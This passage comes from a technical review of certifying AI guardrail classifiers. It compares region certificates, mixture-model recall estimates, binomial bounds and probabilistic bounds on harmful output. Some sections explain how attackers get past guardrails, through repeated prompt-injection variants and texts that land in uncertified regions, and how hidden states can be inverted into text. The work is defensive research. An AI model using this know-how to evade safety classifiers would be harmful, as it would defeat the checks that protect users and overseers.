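For comments A, B and C, a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix gives logits with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The threshold is 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, so P is 99%. With a diagonal covariance matrix, the mean is the same, but the standard deviation rises to 0.76 and P falls to 91%. The two coordinates' effects on the logit partly cancel, and the diagonal matrix overstates the spread because it doesn't account for this.

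Kezins and colleagues call P a certified probability. The formula is exact for the fitted mixture, but the mixture is estimated from the examples. If the vectors of harmful texts follow that mixture, P is the classifier's recall, the share of harmful texts that it flags. P is therefore an estimate of an ordinary test statistic, and it depends on an assumption about the shape of the data.

The calculation is simpler for BERT because its mixture has one component with a full covariance matrix. In the standard fit, the mean and variance of the logit under such a Gaussian equal the mean and variance of the examples' logits. One could therefore get the same P from the mean and variance of the 10,000 logits, without fitting the high-dimensional model.

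### Comparing the mixture with the test records

This simplicity also makes it possible to work backwards from BERT's two probabilities. The paper doesn't do so, but the steps are short:

1. The thresholds of 0.48 and 0.13 correspond to logits of −0.08 and −1.90.
2. A probability of 0.55 means that the mean logit is 0.126 standard deviations above −0.08.
3. A probability that rounds to 1.00 is at least 0.995, which puts the mean at least 2.576 standard deviations above −1.90.
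4. The distance between the two thresholds, 1.82, is therefore at least 2.45 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is at most about 0.74.
5. The mean logit is then between −0.08 and about 0.01.

By this calculation, the average harmful example gets a score of about 0.5 from BERT, almost exactly at the optimal threshold, so a small change in the threshold would have a large effect. Kezins and colleagues interpret the drop from 100% to 55% as a sign of a "sparsely populated safety margin", but by these figures the range between the two thresholds is crowded, since 45% of the modelled distribution lies there.

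On the test records, however, BERT flagged 86 of 100 harmful ones at the same threshold. If its true recall were 55%, the chance of flagging 86 or more would be below one in a billion. Choosing the threshold on those records may have raised the measured recall somewhat, but not by 31 points.

For Llama the two figures disagree in the same direction. The mixture gives a recall of 80%, while the classifier flagged all 100 harmful test records. If a fifth of harmful texts scored below 0.80, the chance that 100 random ones would all score at least 0.80 would be about one in five billion. The two methods roughly agree only for GPT-2, where they give 90% and 85% for the optimal threshold.

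There are at least two possible explanations. First, the logits may not follow a bell curve. If most harmful texts score slightly above BERT's threshold and a minority score far below it, the average can be near the threshold even though the classifier detects most harmful texts. Second, for Llama, the diagonal covariances may give the wrong spread. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that diagonal matrices miss the relationships between coordinates and may understate the spread, but for the logit they can also overstate it, as with A, B and C.

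Alternatively, the 100 test records may have been easier to classify than the 10,000 construction examples. In that case, the mixture would be accurate for the larger set, and the test results would overstate how well the classifiers work on it.

Kezins and colleagues could have settled this by counting what share of the 10,000 construction examples scored above each threshold, since they had already run the classifiers on them. If the examples are independent, the sampling error would be about one percentage point at most. The count would require no assumption about Gaussians, and its difference from P would show how well the mixture describes the logits.

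One potential advantage of a fitted distribution over a count is that it can estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample. If a classifier has flagged every example, the count suggests only that misses are rare, while the fitted curve gives an estimate of how rare. But that estimate depends entirely on the far tail of the curve, where there are no data to check it, and for two of these three classifiers the mixture's estimate was far from the test result even near the middle of the curve.

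### A bound that needs no Gaussian

An older statistical method gives a lower bound on a classifier's recall. Suppose the classifier catches all of 100 fresh harmful texts. If its true recall is r, the probability of this result is r¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when r is about 0.97 and less when r is lower. We can therefore be 95% confident that the recall is at least 97%. The bound rises with the number of texts, to 99% for 300 texts without a miss and 99.9% for about 3,000.

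The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the argument to any number of misses. For BERT's 86 out of 100, its lower limit is about 79% at 95% confidence, if we ignore for now how the threshold was chosen. *Lumos* (2025) uses the method in a general recipe for certifying language-model systems: state a distribution of prompts and a minimum probability of good behaviour, draw independent prompts from the distribution, and calculate the interval from the number of successes. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if no harmful output turns up, the lower limit on the probability of harm is zero. A perfect test result can therefore put an upper limit on how often a guardrail fails, but it can't show whether the guardrail ever fails, as a SAT answer with a real text behind it does.

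The bound requires that the texts are independent draws from the source being described and, normally, that the threshold was fixed before anyone looked at them. The pessimistic thresholds break the second condition, because the 100 harmful records determined them. The 97% bound still holds for this rule, because if more than 3% of harmful texts scored below the threshold, all 100 test records would have had to come from the highest-scoring 97%, and the chance of that is under 5%. It also holds for Llama's threshold of 0.80, since both rules selected it. Youden's rule has no such simple guarantee, so BERT's 79% may be somewhat too high.

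Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, show how a developer can choose the best of several settings without spoiling the bound. Their guardrails are general-purpose language models that follow a written instruction to block or allow each text. The aim is to let through as many harmless texts as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a limit α. They divide the data into three parts:

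1. A program writes 20 candidate instructions using only the training part.
2. Each candidate judges the texts in the certification part. The Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit on its miss rate, and only candidates whose limit is at most α remain.
3. Among these, they select the instruction that lets through the most harmless texts.
4. They measure its performance on the test part, which has played no role until then.

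Someone who tries 20 candidates is more likely to find one that looks good by luck. Jawad and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted chance of error, 10%, among the candidates, so each limit has at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong. This raises the limits moderately. For a candidate that misses none of 100 attacks, the upper limit on its miss rate rises from 2.3% to 5.2%. A developer could use the same procedure to choose among 20 thresholds or 20 versions of a classifier.

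Every instruction that passed stayed within its limit on the test data, across two judge models, two datasets of prompt injections and three values of α. In 4 of these 12 settings, none of the 20 candidates passed. A second method, which rewrites the instructions in response to restricted feedback from the certification data, found a passing instruction in all 12. With α at 10%, its instruction for the smaller judge missed only 2% of attacks in one dataset but blocked 42% of harmless texts.

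### Typical texts and chosen texts

A binomial bound describes an average over texts from one source, but an attacker doesn't draw texts at random. Jawad and colleagues allowed up to N variants of each attack and counted the attack as successful if the guardrail let any of them through. An instruction written by a standard optimiser without a limit on misses had missed 37% of single attacks, and at N = 40 the attacks succeeded 80% of the time. With the instruction certified for α = 10%, at most 7% of attacks succeeded at N = 100, but Jawad and colleagues stress that the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts. It also doesn't cover a change in the mix of attacks or in the judge model.

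Repeated attempts can defeat even a good classifier. If a guardrail misses 3% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Variants of one attack are seldom independent, which may explain why the certified instruction did much better than it would have in the independent case.

An UNSAT answer covers every vector in the region, so however long an attacker searches, they can get past the classifier only with a text whose vector falls outside the region.

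For ordinary traffic, the certificate adds less. Suppose a verifier has certified that the classifier flags everything in a region, and 83 of 100 fresh harmful texts fall inside it. The classifier must flag those 83 and may flag some of the other 17, so testing it directly on all 100 will give a recall of at least 83%. A region certificate can never justify a higher figure for average recall than this direct test.

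The different results support different statements:

| Result | What one can say | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | The region contains at least one vector that the classifier misses. | Whether a harmful text produces that vector, and how common misses are |
| UNSAT | The classifier flags every text whose vector lies in the region, including texts written to evade it. | How much harmful text lies outside the region, and how much harmless text lies inside |
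| Mixture probability | If the vectors of harmful texts follow the fitted mixture, the classifier flags this share of them. | Whether they follow it |
| Binomial bound | With the stated confidence, the classifier flags at least this share of harmful texts from the sampled source. | How it performs on other sources and against attackers who adapt |

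## Connecting the certified region back to real text

A certificate covers vectors, but a company running a guardrail wants to know which texts the guardrail will flag. Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between a region and the texts it should represent. Most vectors in a region don't come from any text, and some texts land in a region where they don't belong.

### Empty space and misplaced sentences

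A rough count shows that very few of the possible vectors can come from text. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and Kezins and colleagues trained their Llama classifier on inputs of up to 1,024 tokens. That allows about 10⁵²³¹ different inputs, including gibberish. If each of a vector's 4,096 coordinates is stored in 16 bits, there are roughly 10¹⁹⁷⁰⁰ possible vectors, so fewer than one in 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ of them can come from an input within that length.

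A mostly empty region can still be useful, because real texts occupy only a small part of the space. A region's volume is therefore a poor guide to how much text it covers. Casadio and colleagues drew boxes around robot questions and their word-level variants. These boxes fill about 6 × 10⁻²³ percent of the box around the whole dataset, yet they contain nearly half of the new variants.

A certified region can also contain sentences that don't belong in it, and this problem is harder to notice. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" When they had the chatbot Vicuna rephrase this, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the user is talking to a robot. If the new sentence's vector lies inside a box that a verifier has certified, the network will provably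 misclassify it as a question about robots.

A region can wrongly include a sentence because of a bad rewording or because the encoder places an unrelated sentence close to the genuine ones. In a region of harmful text, this error makes the guardrail block something harmless, but in a region of safe text it would certify something harmful as safe. Casadio and colleagues therefore accept some false alarms and verify only the category that a filter has to catch.

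### Whether a counterexample has a text behind it

When a verifier returns SAT, a developer would like to read the text that the classifier misses. Kezins and colleagues provide no texts for the corners of their boxes. They write that turning such a vector back into a prompt is "fundamentally impossible" because a single vector compresses everything that came before it.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that this compression almost surely loses nothing in decoder-only models, the left-to-right kind that includes GPT-2 and Llama. Two different texts almost surely get different vectors at the final token. The proof has five steps:

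1. Take two different texts and write the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. Every operation in the network is real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness, so this function is real-analytic too.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a thin curve on a sheet of paper.
3. This function isn't zero everywhere. One can choose weights by hand that make the last position attend to the first token where the texts differ, and the two vectors then differ as well.
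4. Training starts from random weights, and the probability that they fall exactly on the thin set is zero.
5. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it can't flatten a solid part of that space onto a thin set. The probability therefore stays zero after any finite number of steps.

A model's context window allows only finitely many texts, so the result holds for all pairs at once. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train large models with more elaborate methods, so the experiments matter as well. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that coincided. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart at the last layer, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001.

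For guardrails, it matters that the theorem does not cover BERT, which reads text in both directions, and that it applies only to the tokens the model receives. If a classifier cuts off its input after 1,024 tokens, two texts that differ only after that point get the same vector, even if one of them has a harmful ending.

The theorem implies that no two texts share a vector, but it doesn't imply that every vector has a text. The vector of a construction example has a known text, because somebody supplied it. The worst corner of a box is an arbitrary point, and by the count above it almost certainly has no text. Kezins and colleagues are therefore right that one can't normally turn the corner into a prompt, but compression, their explanation for this, is wrong for GPT-2 and Llama. If compression were the obstacle, every SAT answer might correspond to a harmful prompt that can't be recovered,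 but usually no such prompt exists.

### What the recovery methods need

Nikolaou and colleagues also describe an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a text exactly, given the model and the vectors at every token position of one layer. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that vector. It keeps that token, searches for the second in the same way, and continues to the end of the text. For a text of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V trials.

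On 100 GPT-2 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 3,890 seconds when trying tokens in random order. SIPIT also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with weights rounded to 4 bits, after testing about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. It can recover tokens despite errors in the vectors, as long as each error is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors of two candidate tokens.

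Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, need the same kind of input, but from the last layer. For each position, they start with a provisional vector in place of the unknown token and adjust it until the model's output is close to the target. They then look up the nearest real tokens and test them. In GPT-2 small, they recovered 66.9% of ten-token texts exactly when they considered up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustment steps. SIPIT recovered all 100 texts on which they compared the methods and was at least 27 times faster.

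With the slower method, Słowikowski and Majewski measure how far each chosen token's vector is from the target. By the end of a text, the accumulated error was about ten orders of magnitude smaller for exact recoveries than for failed ones, so they could detect a failure without having the original text. For an arbitrary point, however, a large error could mean either that no text produces the point or that the search missed the text that does.

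Neither method can start from a verifier's counterexample, which has a vector only for the final position. Nikolaou and colleagues say that the text can in principle be recovered from the final vector alone, but they leave an efficient algorithm to future work. Trying every text is infeasible, because Llama's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰² texts of 20 tokens. Some earlier methods do start from one vector per text. They train a second model to reconstruct the text from a sentence encoder's output, but the result is usually approximate.

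A developer doesn't need the exact text behind the corner. In the earlier example with three toxic comments, the single box failed at the corner (0.2, 0.2). The classifier misses everything in the triangle between (0.2, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6), which is about 6% of the box. A harmful text anywhere in that triangle would be a real failure, and developers can look for one in large collections of existing texts. If they find none, the triangle may be empty, although searching a finite collection can't prove it.

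Kezins and colleagues advise companies to treat verification results as sensitive, but they consider direct misuse difficult because nobody can decode the counterexamples into text. This is only partly reassuring, since an attacker needs just one text whose representation falls in the missed part of the region.

### What it would take to verify the encoder

The closed-form check proves that the head flags every vector in the region. It doesn't cover the encoder, which determines whether a particular text produces such a vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, the head has 4,097 parameters and the encoder has about 8 billion.

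Running the encoder on a single text shows whether its representation lies in the certified region. A proof about many texts would have to carry a whole set of inputs through the layers. Jia and colleagues did this with boxes that covered every permitted rewording of a film review. If the final box lay inside the certified region, the classifier would provably flag every text in the original set.

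However, these boxes grow too large. Suppose one layer copies a number x, which lies between −1 and 1, into two units, and the next layer subtracts one unit from the other. The true result is always 0. A method that stores only a lower and upper limit for each unit loses the fact that the two are equal, so it calculates a range from −2 to 2. These errors build up. If each of Llama's 32 layers doubled the width of the range, the final range would be about 4 billion times too wide. Attention layers are especially difficult because they multiply quantities that all depend on the same input.

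Casadio and colleagues report that methods based on such limits typically can't certify anything useful in networks with more than about ten layers. Tighter methods track some of the relationships between units. In Casadio and colleagues' survey of earlier work, the largest transformers with deterministic guarantees had around a million parameters, while randomised smoothing had reached about a billion. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input many times and takes the classifier's most common answer, so the guarantee applies to this noisy version of the classifier and has a small chance of being wrong.

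Their own verified network was much smaller, with 30 inputs and layers of 128 and 2 units, or about 4,200 parameters. Most of their experiments placed it on top of an unverified sentence encoder with 22 million parameters. Even with such a small network, the choice of verifier made a large difference. On the same boxes around medical questions, CORA certified 29% and αβ-CROWN 88%. When CORA enclosed the sentences in zonotopes instead of boxes, its share rose to 56%. If approximation matters this much in two layers, a certificate for 32 transformer layers will need far better methods or a specially designed encoder.

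*From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a small working example from robot control, a simulated drone that carries a hanging load through a gate. An encoder with three layers compresses the drone's state from 16 numbers to 8, and three linear scores then classify the state as safe or unsafe. This structure resembles a guardrail, which also applies a weighted sum to the output of a learned encoder.

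Sensors are imprecise, so Wu and colleagues represent the drone's state as a zonotope that contains every state consistent with the measurements. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. The encoder also uses the curved function tanh, which they replace with a straight line plus an interval wide enough to cover the difference. Between 0 and 1, for instance, the line has a slope of 0.76 and the difference is never more than 0.082. The resulting zonotope is guaranteed to contain the encoding of every possible state, and a simple formula gives the lowest value of each linear score over it.

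With this method, the drone passed through the gate safely in all five simulated runs, compared with one of five when the controller checked only the estimated state and two of five with a fixed safety margin. Five runs are a small sample, but the fixed margin did badly because the gap between the score at the estimated state and the lowest score in the set varied up to twelvefold among the three scores. Guardrail developers who lower the threshold a little to cover reworded texts could face the same problem.

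Wu and colleagues did not achieve a formal guarantee for the drone itself. That would also have required accurate predictions of how the encoded state changes over time, and their prediction errors were too large. A guardrail that scores finished text makes no such predictions, so this obstacle wouldn't arise.

Two other obstacles would remain. A transformer has many more layers, and it uses attention as well as simple activation functions. Text also has no counterpart to sensor error, so somebody would still have to define the set of rewordings that the proof starts from.

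### Bounds on the probability of harmful output

Other researchers state their guarantees about the text that a language model writes, without using regions. These guarantees concern how often a model produces harmful text, rather than whether a guardrail flags it.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* concerns a single fixed prompt. A model's possible replies form a tree in which each branch adds a token, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.01, the second has a probability of 0.05 given the first, and the reply is already harmful after these two tokens. The model then writes harmful text with a probability of at least 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Each further harmful branch that the search finds adds to this total. The search covers only part of the tree, so the total is a lower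 bound, and it holds with certainty rather than at some confidence level.

The search uses the model's representations only as a guide. It compares the average vector of harmful replies with that of harmless ones to find the harmful direction, then favours branches that point that way. If the direction is badly chosen, the search finds fewer harmful replies and the bound is weaker but still true. A region that fits the harm badly is worse, because it changes what the certificate means.

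In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful reply, so the probability of one could be anywhere from 0 to 5.2% at 95% confidence. The tree search gave a proven lower bound of 4 × 10⁻⁷, or about one reply in 2.4 million. Both results are for a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the replies are). At 0.2, the lower bound fell to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the result depends on the sampling settings as well as the prompt.

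An outside judge, which can be a person, a classifier or a list of words, decides what counts as harmful. Three of the experiments used lists of three terms, and any reply containing one of the terms counted as harmful, even if the term appeared in a warning. The method also assumes that once a reply becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. This is true for a word list but not always for a human judge, because the rest of a reply may show that an insult at the start was quoted to condemn it.

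*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) calculates an upper bound on risk instead. Its system writes a reply in short passages, called claims, and a guardrail model checks each one. If the guardrail flags a claim as too risky, the system writes it again. The risk of a reply is 1 minus the guardrail's probability that the reply is safe. Kang, Chen and Li average this risk over a set of calibration prompts, then use statistical inequalities to turn the average into an upper bound. With 100 prompts and an average risk of 2%, for example, the bound at 95% confidence is about 7%.

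Kang and colleagues word their theorem as if it limited the risk of an individual reply, but their proof limits the average risk. The bound also requires future prompts to resemble the calibration prompts. To show that rewriting risky claims doesn't otherwise distort the model's output, they also assume that one unsafe claim makes the whole reply unsafe.

The system had the lowest measured risk of the six methods compared on two collections of harmful requests with added text designed to get round the model's safeguards. When the limit was set at 10%, every configuration tested stayed below it. These results are less independent than they look, because the guardrail that steers the writing also scores the finished reply. If the guardrail doesn't detect a kind of harm, the system won't rewrite it and the measured risk won't include it.

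| Guarantee | What it covers | Who or what judges harm | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region certificate | Every text whose vector lies in the region | The people who labelled the examples and drew the region | The region matches the harm |
| Lower bound from the tree search | One model's replies to one prompt at given settings | A person, a classifier or a word list | A harmful beginning makes the whole reply harmful |
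| Upper bound from calibration prompts | A system's average risk over similar prompts | A guardrail model | New prompts resemble the calibration prompts |

Both probability bounds have an advantage over a region because they involve the complete model. They come from running every layer on real text, so they do not require arbitrary vectors or carrying sets through an encoder. They also bound how often harm occurs, which a region certificate cannot do. Unlike a SAT corner, which provides no text, the tree search returns the harmful replies it finds, and developers can use these for further training.

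Against an attacker, however, a region certificate is stronger than an average over calibration prompts or a bound for a single prompt. The attacker can look for unusual prompts to which the average doesn't apply, and a bound for one prompt doesn't limit what the model does with the next.

A company could use both, since the upper bound from Kang and colleagues depends on a guardrail and a region certificate can be used to check one. Texts outside the region would still be a problem. The ballot comment from the first example scored 0.31, so it would add only that much to the total risk, although a reader who considers it toxic would count it as 1.
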